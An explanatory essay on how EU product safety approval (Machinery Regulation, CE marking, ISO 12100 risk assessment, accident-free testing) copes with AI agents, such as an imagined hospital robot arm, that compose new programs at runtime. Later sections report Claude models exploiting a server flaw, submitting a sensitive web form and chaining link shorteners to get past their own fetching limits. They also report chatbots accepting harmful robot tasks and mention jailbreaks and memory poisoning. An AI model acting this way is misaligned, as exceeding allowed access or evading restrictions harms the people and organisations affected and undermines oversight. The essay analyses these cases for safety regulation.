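# Product safety rules and AI agents that compose new behaviour at runtime

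## How products are approved as safe before sale

Product safety law sets the conditions that a product must meet before anyone may sell it. In the European Union, the manufacturer of a machine has to show in advance that it meets a set of legal safety goals. In this procedure, called conformity assessment, the manufacturer describes what the machine is for, identifies the ways it could hurt someone, and uses calculations and tests to check how it behaves. Legislators designed the procedure for machines that do the same few things for as long as they last. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools or a body, with little human approval between steps. The procedure suits AI agents poorly because they may make plans that nobody described, assessed or tested before the sale.

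How much that matters depends on what the procedure consists of, so it helps to watch an ordinary machine go through it first.

### A table saw goes to market

A table saw in a joinery workshop, for example, has a motor and a round blade that stands up through a slot in a flat table, and a worker pushes the wood through by hand. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply to such saws. An older directive applies until then, and the main steps are much the same under both.

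The saw has to meet the essential health and safety requirements in an annex to the Regulation. For example, a machine must not start unexpectedly, nothing may keep it from stopping once someone has given the stop command, and a fault in its control system must not create a dangerous situation. These requirements deliberately set the goal and leave the solution to the manufacturer. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, contrasts this "New Approach" with the "Old Approach" of European law, which put technical specifications into the legal text. A saw maker who has to keep the blade from throwing wood back at the worker can fit a riving knife, a thin fin behind the blade, or use a better solution.

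The manufacturer carries out a risk assessment to find out which requirements apply to the saw. The assessment starts with the machine's limits, meaning its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. Intended use is use in line with the instructions, so the manufacturer defines it. Foreseeable misuse is use outside the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour", such as removing the blade guard to finish a job faster. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards, such as contact with the blade, thrown wood, noise and dust. It estimates each risk from the severity and probability of the injury and decides whether the risk needs reducing. If so, it must first change the design, then add guards and other protective devices, and only then warn users about the risk that remains. A warning cannot replace a guard that the manufacturer could have fitted. The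 manufacturer then repeats the assessment, because a new guard can create new hazards.

Some basic duties on safe design, marking and instructions always apply. The other essential requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, so the manufacturer uses the list of hazards to decide which requirements to work through. If a hazard is missing from the list, its requirement still applies legally, but in practice the manufacturer overlooks it too.

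Goals this general are hard to design for, so most manufacturers want a harmonised standard. European standardisation organisations write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who uses one can follow specified measures and test methods instead of working out its own way to show that the product meets those requirements. According to Mahler, over a thousand technical standards were attached to the old directive.

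Whether anyone outside the company has to look at the saw depends on two lists in the Regulation.

| Where the machine appears | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| On neither list | A simple conveyor | The manufacturer alone |
| Annex I, Part B | Hand-fed circular saws, portable chainsaws, injection-moulding machines with manual loading | The manufacturer alone, if harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications cover every relevant requirement and the design follows them; otherwise a notified body |
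| Annex I, Part A | Vehicle servicing lifts, cartridge-operated fixing tools | Always a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a state has designated for this work. It can examine one specimen of a design, after which the manufacturer declares that every unit it builds matches the specimen. It can also approve the manufacturer's quality system as a whole, or check a single machine. The table saw sits in the middle row, so its maker can avoid all this by following the right standards to the letter. (Part A also covers certain safety systems that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", a term that needs a section of its own.)

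The manufacturer puts the evidence in a technical file, along with a complete description of the saw and its intended use, the risk assessment, the drawings, the standards applied, the test results and the instructions. If software affects safety, an authority with good reason can also ask for the source code or programming logic. The manufacturer must keep the file for at least ten years. It also signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the saw's compliance, and puts the CE marking on the machine.

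The European Commission's *The Blue Guide* (2024) explains that the CE marking is the manufacturer's own declaration and that only the manufacturer can affix it, though people often take it for an official seal. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters. Most machinery is therefore "approved" only in a loose sense. A machine on neither list can reach its first customer without being examined by a public authority or an independent expert.

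### Why safety is judged at the moment of sale

All of these duties are triggered by one event, "placing on the market". In the European Union's Machinery Regulation, this means the first time someone supplies a product for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's guidance explains that each individual unit is placed on the market only once, and that the date determines which rules it has to meet. If one saw is placed on the market on 19 January 2027 and an identical one two days later, the two will be subject to different laws.

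Products are assessed before sale partly because of trade. Once a saw complies, no member state may obstruct its sale on the safety grounds that the Regulation covers. That guarantee needs a fixed date, because otherwise a dealer's stock could become illegal whenever the rules changed. The other reason is that the manufacturer has the most control before the sale, when it knows the design better than anyone and can still alter it. Afterwards, the owner installs the machine, maintains it and decides who uses it. The Regulation allows for this division by letting member states add rules to protect workers during installation and use, as long as those rules do not allow changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation.

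Approval before sale works well for a table saw because the safety assessment remains valid as the saw ages. The manufacturer has to consider the saw's whole foreseeable life, including dismantling and scrapping. It can do so with some confidence because wear and careless owners are familiar problems, and the blade will not start moving in a new way years after the sale.

Safety rules also apply after the sale. National market surveillance authorities check products in circulation, and the European Commission says these checks range from controls of formal requirements to laboratory examinations. An authority with sufficient reason to believe that a machine presents a risk must evaluate it, and can require a correction and ultimately force a withdrawal or recall. It can also act against a machine that meets every requirement but proves dangerous. Manufacturers must correct products they have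 reason to think are non-compliant and, where the risks warrant it, test samples of what they have sold. A big enough change to a machine in use, called a "substantial modification", can trigger a new assessment. Still, the system relies mainly on checks before sale, and authorities often have reason to suspect a product only after something has gone wrong.

In the United States, by contrast, no general federal procedure requires manufacturers to show that an industrial machine is safe before selling it, and there is no equivalent of the CE marking. The main duties fall on employers. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, they must keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, and federal workplace rules require guards on dangerous machine parts. Much of the technical detail comes from voluntary standards, such as the ANSI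 B11 series for machinery and R15.06 for industrial robots, which customers often write into their purchase contracts. An American workshop that buys the table saw is therefore responsible to the inspector for its blade guard, while the manufacturer is mostly held to account later, through product liability claims.

### From the 2006 directive to the 2023 regulation

The older law that still governs machinery is the Machinery Directive of 2006, which has been mandatory since 2009 (National Standards Authority of Ireland, 2024). It already followed the New Approach. In 2008 the EU turned that approach into a common template, the New Legislative Framework, through a decision with model provisions for product laws and a regulation that covers, among other things, accreditation and the general principles of the CE marking. The Product Compliance Institute (2025) counts 30 EU acts that the framework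 aligns. Terms such as "manufacturer", "notified body" and "placing on the market" can therefore mean the same thing for different kinds of product, but a weakness in the template can also affect all of them. The framework is under review. The Commission's work programme for 2026 groups that review with two others, on standardisation and market surveillance, under the name "European product act" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

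In its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2020), the European Commission officially raised doubts about how well these rules would work for AI. The Commission thought that the existing rules, which are technology-neutral, covered AI products. If a manufacturer can determine a product's future behaviour in advance, the ordinary risk assessment already has to cover it. Where the manufacturer cannot, the Commission warned, the assessment made before sale "may no longer reflect the use, functioning or behaviour of the product". It suggested a new risk assessment for products that change in important ways during their lifetime, such as by gaining a function the manufacturer had not foreseen. It named the Machinery Directive and the New Legislative Framework among the laws with gaps.

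The European Commission took up that finding in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). One reason it gave for replacing the directive was concern about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine-learning applications before sale. It also cited robots that work beside people, connected machines, software updates that change a machine's behaviour after sale, and the directive's lack of requirements for driverless vehicles. The Commission kept the basic method, writing that the New Approach would be "fully preserved". The legislators adopted the Machinery Regulation on that basis in June 2023, with a 42-month transition period.

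The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains requirements for "high-risk" AI systems that would have applied to some machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the EU is moving these requirements into the Machinery Regulation itself. The Commission must add them through secondary legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. The French occupational-risk body EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that how well this works will depend on what that legislation contains. For now, manufacturers of AI-driven machines know when the new Regulation starts to apply, but part of its text is not final.

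### A robot arm in a hospital store

The same procedure can be applied to a different machine, an imaginary mobile robot arm that will serve as the example from here on. It works in a hospital store that holds gloves, syringes, infusion bags and cleaning supplies. The robot has a wheeled base, one arm with a gripper, and cameras. Its manufacturer has given it 20 built-in skills, such as driving to a shelf, opening a drawer, gripping a box and handing an object to a person. Staff give it instructions by talking to it. When a nurse asks it to bring two boxes of gloves and move the crate in front of the fridge, an AI model in the robot chooses the skills, puts them in order, sets the positions and speeds, and runs the result as a motion program. Quite possibly, nobody has run that program before.

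This is runtime composition, in which the robot builds a new program while it operates, using abilities it already has. Its trained model does not change, and nobody installs anything.

The arm is machinery in the legal sense. The Machinery Regulation defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts with a drive system, at least one of which moves. Mahler, who uses the example of a service robot that finds its way around a hospital, notes that the regulation never uses the word "robot" but that robots will regularly meet this definition. The arm is not a medical device, because it carries supplies and treats nobody. A robot arm as such is on neither of the two lists, so its manufacturer can do the assessment itself unless the arm's safety functions rely on the kind of machine learning in Part A. The definition also requires the parts to be joined "for a specific application", which is harder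 to state for the arm than for the saw. The saw's application is cutting wood, while the arm's manufacturer would have to write something like "fetching, moving and storing supplies on request", which leaves much of the application to the person making the request.

The approval process assumes that the use, the hazards, the tested behaviour and the product itself are fixed. The use includes whatever the instructions describe and any misuse that the manufacturer can predict from human habits, but each spoken request to the arm partly determines its use. The hazards are those that the manufacturer could identify from that use. It is easier to list what happens when the gripper drops a box than when the arm stacks three boxes on a trolley that a colleague is about to push away.

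The results in the technical file describe the behaviour that was tested. A test of the saw's guard also covers what the guard will do next year. Tests of the arm cover its 20 skills and whichever combinations of them the test engineers tried. The manufacturer signs for a particular model, with a serial number and, under the new Regulation, a record of the installed software it needs to operate safely. After the arm has spent a year writing its own programs, that record will be the same as it was on the day of delivery.

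## How an AI agent's behaviour changes after sale

The hospital arm's behaviour can change after the sale in four ways. The arm can compose new behaviour at runtime, the manufacturer can send it a new software version, it can retrain its own model on data from the store, and it can collect notes and saved programs. Each of these changes a different part of the machine, so each leaves different evidence for an inspector.

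| Route | What goes in | What changes in the robot | What comes out | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | New files from the manufacturer | Program code, the trained model or both | A version that behaves differently from that day on | A new version number |
| Learning in deployment | Data from the robot's own work | The trained model | A slightly different model after each round of training | An altered model file, perhaps under the old version number |
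| Memory and stored skills | Past requests, results and programs | Text or code that the model reads | Different choices on later requests | New entries in the store; same model file |
| Runtime composition | A request and the current camera view | Nothing lasting | A new program and a new motion | A log, if the manufacturer built one |

### Updates and learning in deployment

To update the arm, the manufacturer trains or programs a new version, tests it and sends it out. The arm may get better at telling glove sizes apart but worse at opening one make of drawer, because retraining a neural network can disrupt abilities it already had. But the change happens on a known date, and the manufacturer can run the old and new versions through the same tests.

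However, the robot's manufacturer may not control every update. Many AI agents send their requests to a language model that another company runs on its own servers. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that EU law regulates the agent and the general-purpose model it uses separately, and that different companies may be responsible for them. If the supplier replaces the hosted model, the robot may behave differently even though none of the files on it have changed. To keep the model fixed, the manufacturer needs a copy on the robot or on the premises, or a contract that guarantees a particular version.

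Learning in deployment happens inside the product. Suppose the arm records every grip and whether the box slipped, and each night adjusts its gripping model to make the successful grips more likely. By morning it has a model that nobody has tested. An inspector could compare the old and new model files and see that they differ, but could not work out from them how the arm will now behave, because the files consist of millions of numbers with no individual meaning. Two identical arms in two hospitals would gradually come to behave differently. If the manufacturer instead collects the data from all its arms, retrains the model in its own laboratory and ships the result as an update, someone can test the new model first.

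An AI system can adapt without being retrained. Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Nannini and colleagues read that phrase as covering memory, adjustment to feedback and in-context learning (picking up a pattern from examples in the input), none of which changes the trained model.

### Memory and stored skills

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. The software around it has to store any relevant information from the past and add it to the model's input. If a nurse tells the arm that infusion bags belong on the lower shelf, the software can save a note and include it in the input next time, so that the same model makes a different plan.

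The software can store programs as well as notes. When a motion program works, the arm can save it under a name and call it later as if it were a 21st skill, and later programs can build on it. Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, kept a library of such programs in 2023. Manufacturers have good reason to want such a library. *CaP-X* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents that control robots by writing code, lists automatic skill synthesis among the techniques that together make these agents substantially more robust.

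A bad entry in the store does more lasting damage than a bad program, which is over in a minute. If the arm records a full crate as empty, the mistake will affect every request involving that crate until somebody deletes the note. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes a deliberate version called memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the stored experience so that the unsafe behaviour keeps coming back.

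Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, has tried to put numbers on how fast behaviour can shift while the model stays fixed. The subject is teams of language-model agents that pass office work to one another. Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures into one score:

ASI = 0.30 C + 0.25 T + 0.25 I + 0.20 B

C stands for the consistency of the agents' answers and reasoning, and T for which tools they use, in what order and with what settings. I covers coordination between agents. B covers the length of their output, new kinds of error, and how often a person has to step in. Each letter is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath calculates the score over a moving window of 50 interactions and flags drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

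Across 847 workflows, the score fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Systems that had drifted badly completed 50.6% of their tasks, against 87.3% for stable ones, and people had to intervene about three times as often. Rath offers several explanations, including that the model's input fills with stale material and that the agents' own output becomes their later input, so a small quirk reinforces itself. Tests of fewer than 50 turns would have caught only a quarter of the eventual cases of drift.

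However, all 847 workflows were simulated. Rath modelled the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3-generation models, which are no longer current, and also generated the labels for correct answers. The "observation windows" of up to 18 months mentioned in the paper's limitations section are simulated too. The result on human intervention is partly built in, because the intervention rate is one of the 12 measures in the score. The figures therefore follow from Rath's assumptions about how drift grows, and nobody could use them to predict how quickly a hospital arm would change.

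The index itself may be more useful, because a manufacturer could calculate the tool-use part from the arm's log and compare this month's skills, sequences and speeds with those from the acceptance tests. Among other remedies, Rath suggests clearing the accumulated context and starting again from the original instructions. An arm reset this way every night could not build up habits from old context, but it would also lose the information about where the nurse wants the infusion bags.

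### Composing a program on request

The arm needs no memory to produce new behaviour. It can do so on its first day, in response to the nurse's request about the gloves and the crate.

The software turns the spoken request into text, adds the current camera image and a description of the 20 skills, and gives all of this to the model. The model then makes a plan. The crate has to go somewhere and the gloves have to go to the nurse, so it can save a trip by using the crate as a tray. It writes a program along these lines:

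```
for box in find("box of gloves", count=2):
    drive_to(box)
    grip(box)
    drive_to(crate)
    place(box, on=crate)
lift(crate, speed=0.3)
drive_to(nurse, speed=0.8)
```

The manufacturer wrote and tested each skill (finding, driving, gripping, placing and lifting), but the model supplied the order, the loop, the speeds and the idea of using a crate as a tray. Motion software converts each line of the program into movements of the wheels and joints, and the arm sets off with two loose boxes on top of the crate. The boxes can slide off when the arm brakes, and the pile may block a camera's view of someone in the way. When the program ends, the software may simply discard it, and the model file contains no record of it.

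*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) traces the basic techniques to three systems from 2022 and 2023. SayCan matched commands in everyday language to actions the robot could perform, Code as Policies had a language model write the control code, and RT-2 combined perception and control in a single trained model. Even a robot limited to a fixed list of 20 skills has 3.2 million possible five-step sequences, not counting differences in speed or position.

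Recent research robots work much like the imaginary arm. In *MoCaP* (2026), which describes a mobile robot, the model writes a Python program using the instruction, some starting guidance drawn from videos of people, the current camera image with a summary of the robot's state, and the conversation history. The robot runs the program, and the model receives the result and a new image in the next round. Even if the instruction stays the same, a failed grasp or a trolley in a new place can therefore lead to a different program. Ordinary code below the model performs some checks, such as rejecting a grasp if the open gripper would sweep through another object that the cameras have seen. A check like that would apply to every grasp the hospital arm makes, but it would not establish whether a crate makes a safe tray.

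*Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) isolates the effect of composition more cleanly, because the researchers kept the model, the low-level interface and the written descriptions of the skills fixed. The 27-billion-parameter model runs on a single workstation, so no outside supplier could replace it. The agent started from a procedure documented for one object and adapted it to others by writing additional code, both to control the robot and to interpret its camera images. Nobody retrained the model or did any further programming by hand.

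A language model can also write robot code well before anyone uses it. In one part of *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a model develops a program over 10 practice episodes, and the program then runs unchanged in the tests. A manufacturer could put a program fixed in this way through the same assessment as the table saw, whether a person or a model wrote it. Approval becomes difficult when the model writes the program after the sale, in response to a request.

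Other robots never produce a program that a person could read. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands, much as a language model produces words. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T N1 and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER among the important robot models of 2025, and reports that robots had already unpacked groceries with little prior context. If such a robot stacked the gloves on the crate, an investigator would have images and joint positions to examine, but no code that mentions a tray.

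A robot can also combine the two designs, with an agent that calls fixed movement models as its skills. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cites *Harness VLA*, on memory-guided agents that steer frozen vision-language-action models, and *RoboICL*, on in-context learning for robots with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The titles suggest that researchers are looking for ways to get new robot behaviour without retraining.

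### Harm from ordinary abilities

The crate used as a tray is an invented example. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would reject harmful tasks for a robot. The study asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to imagine a model controlling a robot that had arms, accurate descriptions of its surroundings and the ability to talk to people. The chatbots then rated 31 harmful tasks, including theft and blackmail, as acceptable or unacceptable and judged how feasible they were.

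The researchers count a system as unsafe if it accepts even one harmful task, and all four accepted at least one. HuggingChat (running Meta's Llama 2) accepted 10, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) eight, Google's Gemini three, and Microsoft's Copilot (GPT-4) one. The models were better at recognising an offence when it was named than when it was described. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

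The only task all four accepted was taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission. In a hospital, this could easily happen without bad intent. A nurse might ask the arm to clear the corridor, and the arm picks up a walking frame, drives to the storeroom and puts it down. It has performed each action correctly in testing, but a patient may now try to stand up without the frame.

The same paper also looked at settings a robot might choose for a particular person. When the researchers asked how far away someone would want a robot to stand, an older GPT-3.5 model answered "far" only for an autistic person, and Mistral 7B did so for atheist and Jewish people. A model that composes motion programs may have to choose this distance, and a description of the person can change its choice in ways the manufacturer never specified.

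These results do not give a failure rate for robots on sale today, because no robot moved, the chatbots rated tasks instead of planning them, and each rated the list only once per version of the prompt. The models are also three years old, and the drop from ten accepted tasks to one suggests that better models may do better. Planning may be harder than rating, though. Qin and colleagues cite SafeAgentBench, a test of task planning by simulated household robots and similar agents, in which even the safest system rejected only 10% of the hazardous tasks.

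Some of the best evidence on recent models comes from software agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by the company's Claude models. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

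Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It left out some details to protect the organisations involved, which makes the severity harder for outsiders to judge. The company nevertheless cut off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

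The link-shortening case is the closest to the arm's problem. Claude was allowed to fetch web pages, within limits, and shortening a link is harmless by itself. By combining the two, Claude got around a deliberate limit, and testing each action separately would probably not have revealed this. Similarly, if the arm's software forbids it to drive into a marked area, it might still push a crate into the area and hit somebody with it.

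### New behaviour, chance, faults and misuse

Surprising behaviour from the arm may not be new behaviour. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same request can send the arm down the left aisle on Monday and the right aisle on Tuesday. If the manufacturer assessed both routes, this is random variation (testing addresses how often the arm succeeds over many attempts). If the arm drops a box because a gripper pad has worn smooth, that is a malfunction, and the same program would have worked with a new pad. If a porter tells it to block a colleague's way as a joke, that is misuse.

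The falling gloves fit none of these descriptions. Every part worked to specification and the nurse made an honest request, but nobody had assessed what happens when the arm carries a loose pile. Perlo and colleagues separate malicious harm from accidental harm, and they count hardware faults, misunderstood situations and other unanticipated behaviour as accidents. It helps manufacturers to separate hardware faults from the other accidents because they need different fixes, and replacing the gripper pad will not stop the arm from using a crate as a tray.

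The causes can overlap. If an investigator replays the nurse's request 500 times and the arm stacks the gloves once, chance played a part, but the manufacturer had also never assessed that behaviour. Misuse can produce new behaviour too. Perlo and colleagues note that robots inherit language models' vulnerability to "jailbreaks", wording that gets a model past its restrictions. Someone who uses a jailbreak may cause the robot to generate a motion program that nobody has seen before. The manufacturer must account for such misuse where it is foreseeable.

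To replay the request, the investigator needs the nurse's words, the camera images, the contents of the memory, the program and the exact version of the model. The model file doesn't contain the first four. If the manufacturer didn't build in a log, the investigator may find no difference between the arm that dropped the gloves and the arm that passed its tests.

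## Risk assessment and testing of behaviour nobody has listed

Before selling the arm, its manufacturer has to judge whether programs the arm will write later could hurt someone. The manufacturer can analyse possible hazards on paper and observe the arm in operation. Machine makers have established methods for both, but these depend on knowing roughly what the machine will do.

### The steps of ISO 12100

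To assess risks on paper, machine makers usually use *Safety of machinery* (2010), known as ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO is revising it. The October 2025 draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the main steps and adds remarks on AI, remote software updates and cybersecurity. The Italian trade site Certifico reports that voting on a third draft closed in September 2026. It also warns that the 2010 edition is not harmonised under the Machinery Regulation and does not cover all of its requirements. The Regulation may therefore start to apply in January without an up-to-date general standard to support it.

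The designer begins by setting the machine's limits: how it will be used and by whom, how far it moves, how long it lasts, and what materials and surroundings it can handle. The arm's manufacturer can specify most of these as easily as the saw's manufacturer can. It might state that the arm reaches 1.2 metres, lifts 8 kilograms, drives no faster than 1 metre per second and works only on dry, level floors. The use is harder to specify. If the instructions say that staff can ask for supplies in their own words, the nurse's request for gloves was intended use, and the manufacturer can hardly deny responsibility for the tray.

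Next, the designer looks for hazards using a list of tasks, which ISO defines as things a person does on or near the machine. The draft gives a minimum of 15, including setting up, programming, feeding in material, clearing a jam, cleaning and repair. For each task, the designer considers what could injure people. This works well for a table saw, because the saw does one thing and most of the variety comes from the people around it, but much of the variety with the arm comes from the machine itself. Programming is on the list, but the drafters probably had in mind a technician who writes a program and checks it before anyone relies on it, not a nurse who programs the arm in one sentence while walking past and never sees the program.

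The designer also has to consider both normal operation and malfunction. The draft adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI to its list of causes of malfunction, and gives the example of a system whose rate of false positives or false negatives exceeds an acceptable limit. This would cover a camera system that starts to overlook people, but not the tray, because every part of the arm worked as it should. An assessor could call the tray a design deficiency, which is also on the list, but only after thinking of that scenario.

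Reasonably foreseeable misuse adds a second list, based on how people behave. The draft includes lapses of concentration, reflexes when something goes wrong, pressure to keep a machine running, and the habit of taking the easiest way to get a job done. The arm's manufacturer can predict many misuses from this list. Staff will ask the arm to hold a fire door open, carry an open cup of coffee or reach over a colleague's head for a box, because they might ask a helpful person to do the same. The assessment excludes illegal or unpredictable misuse, although the designer must still consider cyberattacks that could affect safety. None of this leads the designer to the tray, because no person suggested it.

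The designer estimates the probability of harm from how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens and whether people can get out of the way. Two falling boxes of gloves would do little harm, but if the same program stacked glass bottles, they could cut someone. ISO tells designers to consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur. Designers normally estimate how often an event happens from reliability data, accident records or similar machines. A program written this morning has no record, so nobody knows how often the arm will stack loose items on a crate.

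ISO also restricts comparisons between machines. If a designer compares a band saw for meat with one for wood, the designer needs to assess the risks from the different material separately. The arm may handle a different material with each request.

Risk estimates involve judgement even for ordinary machines. The Bureau of Indian Standards, in its guidance on applying ISO 12100, accepts that different teams analysing similar situations will not always reach the same detailed results.

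If a risk needs reducing, the designer uses design, protection and information in the same fixed order as for the saw. Limiting the arm's speed is a design measure, a scanner that stops the base when someone comes near is protection, and a handbook warning about open containers is information. ISO puts design first because it is likely to remain effective, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Design and protection can also help against hazards that nobody has thought of, since the arm's speed limit applies in every program, but information can't because the manufacturer can only warn about risks it knows.

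The manufacturer could also put a warning, such as "never carry loose items on a crate", in the text that the model receives with each request. ISO's order has no obvious place for a warning addressed to the machine. It seems closer to information than to design, because the model may not follow it. Someone also has to think of the danger of carrying loose items on a crate before they can write the warning.

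One of the draft's conditions for adequate risk reduction is that the designer has considered "all operating conditions". A saw maker can reasonably claim to have done this, but the arm's manufacturer can claim it only by considering kinds of operation instead of individual programs.

### Three million sequences

Suppose the manufacturer tried to list the individual programs anyway. With 20 skills, and with repeats allowed, the number of sequences of one to five steps is:

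20 + 20² + 20³ + 20⁴ + 20⁵ = 3,368,420

At one minute per test, a single arm running without a break would need about six years and five months. Twenty arms could finish in four months, which a determined company might accept.

However, most skills need an object. If every step can involve any of 30 objects, the arm has 600 options at each step instead of 20.

| Steps | Sequences of skills | Sequences with 30 possible objects at each step |
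|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 600 |
| 2 | 400 | 360,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 216 million |
| 4 | 160,000 | about 130 billion |
| 5 | 3,200,000 | about 78 trillion |

One arm would now need about 148 million years to test every five-step sequence, and the count still leaves out places, speeds, how full the crate is and who is in the room. Five steps is also a short program. The one for the nurse's gloves has 11 steps once the loop is written out, and 20 skills can form about 205 trillion sequences of that length, before counting objects.

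Most of these sequences are nonsense, such as opening the same drawer five times, and a language model would rarely write them. If only one in a thousand made sense, there would be about 3,400 sequences without objects, which a test team could run in a few days, but still 78 billion with objects.

The manufacturer could instead test every pair of skills, since hazards may arise where one action leads into the next. There are only 400 pairs, including "place, then lift". The arm would probably pass that test, because the tester would have it place a box on a shelf and then lift a different box. The gloves are at risk only when the arm places them loose on an object, lifts that same object and then drives off at 0.8 metres per second.

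### Grouping hazards by type

A safety engineer would object that machine assessments list hazards, not everything a machine might do. A saw manufacturer treats contact with the blade as one hazard, whatever the wood, and the same guard protects the worker during every cut.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on machine learning, applies this reasoning to machines whose behaviour varies. One example is a laser cutter that uses over 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins to remove finished parts from a metal sheet. If a part sticks, the machine keeps trying other ways to remove it, and other machines of the same type can use the results to do better on their first attempt. Nobody could list what it will try, but ISO sees no additional hazard, because guards keep people away from the cutting table.

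In an example closer to the hospital arm, ISO compares a driverless truck that follows fixed routes, mostly separated from people, with one that uses AI to choose its own routes and speeds through areas where people work. The identified hazard is the same for both trucks, collision with bystanders or obstacles. The AI raises the estimated risk because the truck may go faster, turn suddenly or enter places without enough clearance. Instead of guards, the second truck has sensors that make it slow down, stop or take another route when they detect someone, and a speed limit low enough that contact does no harm. ISO concludes that the ordinary method can deal completely with the risks of AI, provided the manufacturer addresses them within the limits of use it has specified.

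Grouping is a good answer to the counting argument for collisions, because someone can work out the worst case for the whole group and choose a protective limit that holds for any program. The manufacturer can treat the arm as a moving mass with a known weight and top speed, whatever made it turn left.

Falling loads are harder to group. The manufacturer can easily name the worst case, perhaps an 8-kilogram crate falling from head height, but can't make it harmless by slowing the arm down. It could forbid the arm to lift anything heavy or breakable above waist height, but the arm would then be of little use in a store with shelves. To allow some lifts and forbid others, the manufacturer has to know more about each program than its hazard type.

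Grouping also fails when the harm comes from the situation the arm leaves behind. The arm can put a patient's walking frame in the storeroom while moving slowly, touching nobody and dropping nothing, but the patient is left without the frame. A crate it leaves in front of a fire exit does no harm until there is a fire. A hazard list built around moving parts, electricity, heat and noise would not help an assessor identify either hazard, and no single worst case covers everything that might be missing or in the way in a hospital.

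A program can even undo the protection for a group that the manufacturer had dealt with properly. If the arm relies on its cameras to avoid collisions, a tall enough pile on the crate may hide a person it is supposed to avoid. ISO tells designers to consider combinations of hazards, and a designer might well catch this one. But the arm can create combinations that the designer did not consider, and some of them may disable the protection that the grouping relied on.

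ISO's technical report limits its conclusion by excluding machine learning "designed to act beyond specified limits" with unpredictable effects. It also excludes safety systems that use AI, and the truck comparison estimates only the risk of collision. The arm stays within specified limits of speed, reach and load. "Fetching, moving and storing supplies on request" is probably not a limit in the same sense, because it excludes so little.

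The EU's Machinery Regulation lets the Commission add a category of machinery to the list that always requires assessment by a notified body (an outside examiner) if the category carries a serious inherent risk and existing assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. Such an examiner might well notice the fire exit, but would have no better list of the arm's future programs than the manufacturer has.

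### What a test without accidents proves

Testing might show that a product is safe even if nobody has listed everything it could do. If 1,000 robot arms worked in real hospitals for long enough and nobody got hurt, it would hardly matter whether the risk assessment had considered trays.

How long is long enough follows from a short calculation. Suppose harmful events happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the test has to be so long that an arm with that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without an event:

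e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one harmful event per million hours, T is about 3 million hours, which would take a single arm 342 years. A thousand arms working day and night would take 125 days, but one harmful event during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Even at the target rate, 1,000 arms working 12 hours a day would cause about four harmful events a year, so the target is not too strict. A simulator could get through the hours faster, but the tester would then have to show that simulated boxes slide off a crate as real ones do.

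The calculation assumes that the arms behave in service as they did in the test, and that the conditions of use are the same. Both assumptions are roughly true of a saw. Users may cut harder wood than the testers did, but the range of hardness is narrow and testers can test both ends of it.

Runtime composition does not by itself break these assumptions, because the formula does not require any program to occur twice. If the model stays fixed and the requests in service come in the same proportions as in the test, the test is a fair sample of service even when both are full of new programs. However, the manufacturer cannot guarantee that the proportions will match.

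Suppose the arms spent 0.1% of the test, or 3,000 of its 3 million hours, carrying loose piles. The absence of accidents in those hours shows only that the rate is below one per thousand hours of carrying piles. Staff at another hospital that buys the arm then discover that it will bring six things at once, and the arm there spends 10% of its time carrying piles. The test results are compatible with one accident every 10,000 hours at that hospital, a hundred times the rate they seemed to rule out, even though nobody has changed or misused the arm. If a kind of behaviour never came up in the test, the test puts no limit on its accident rate.

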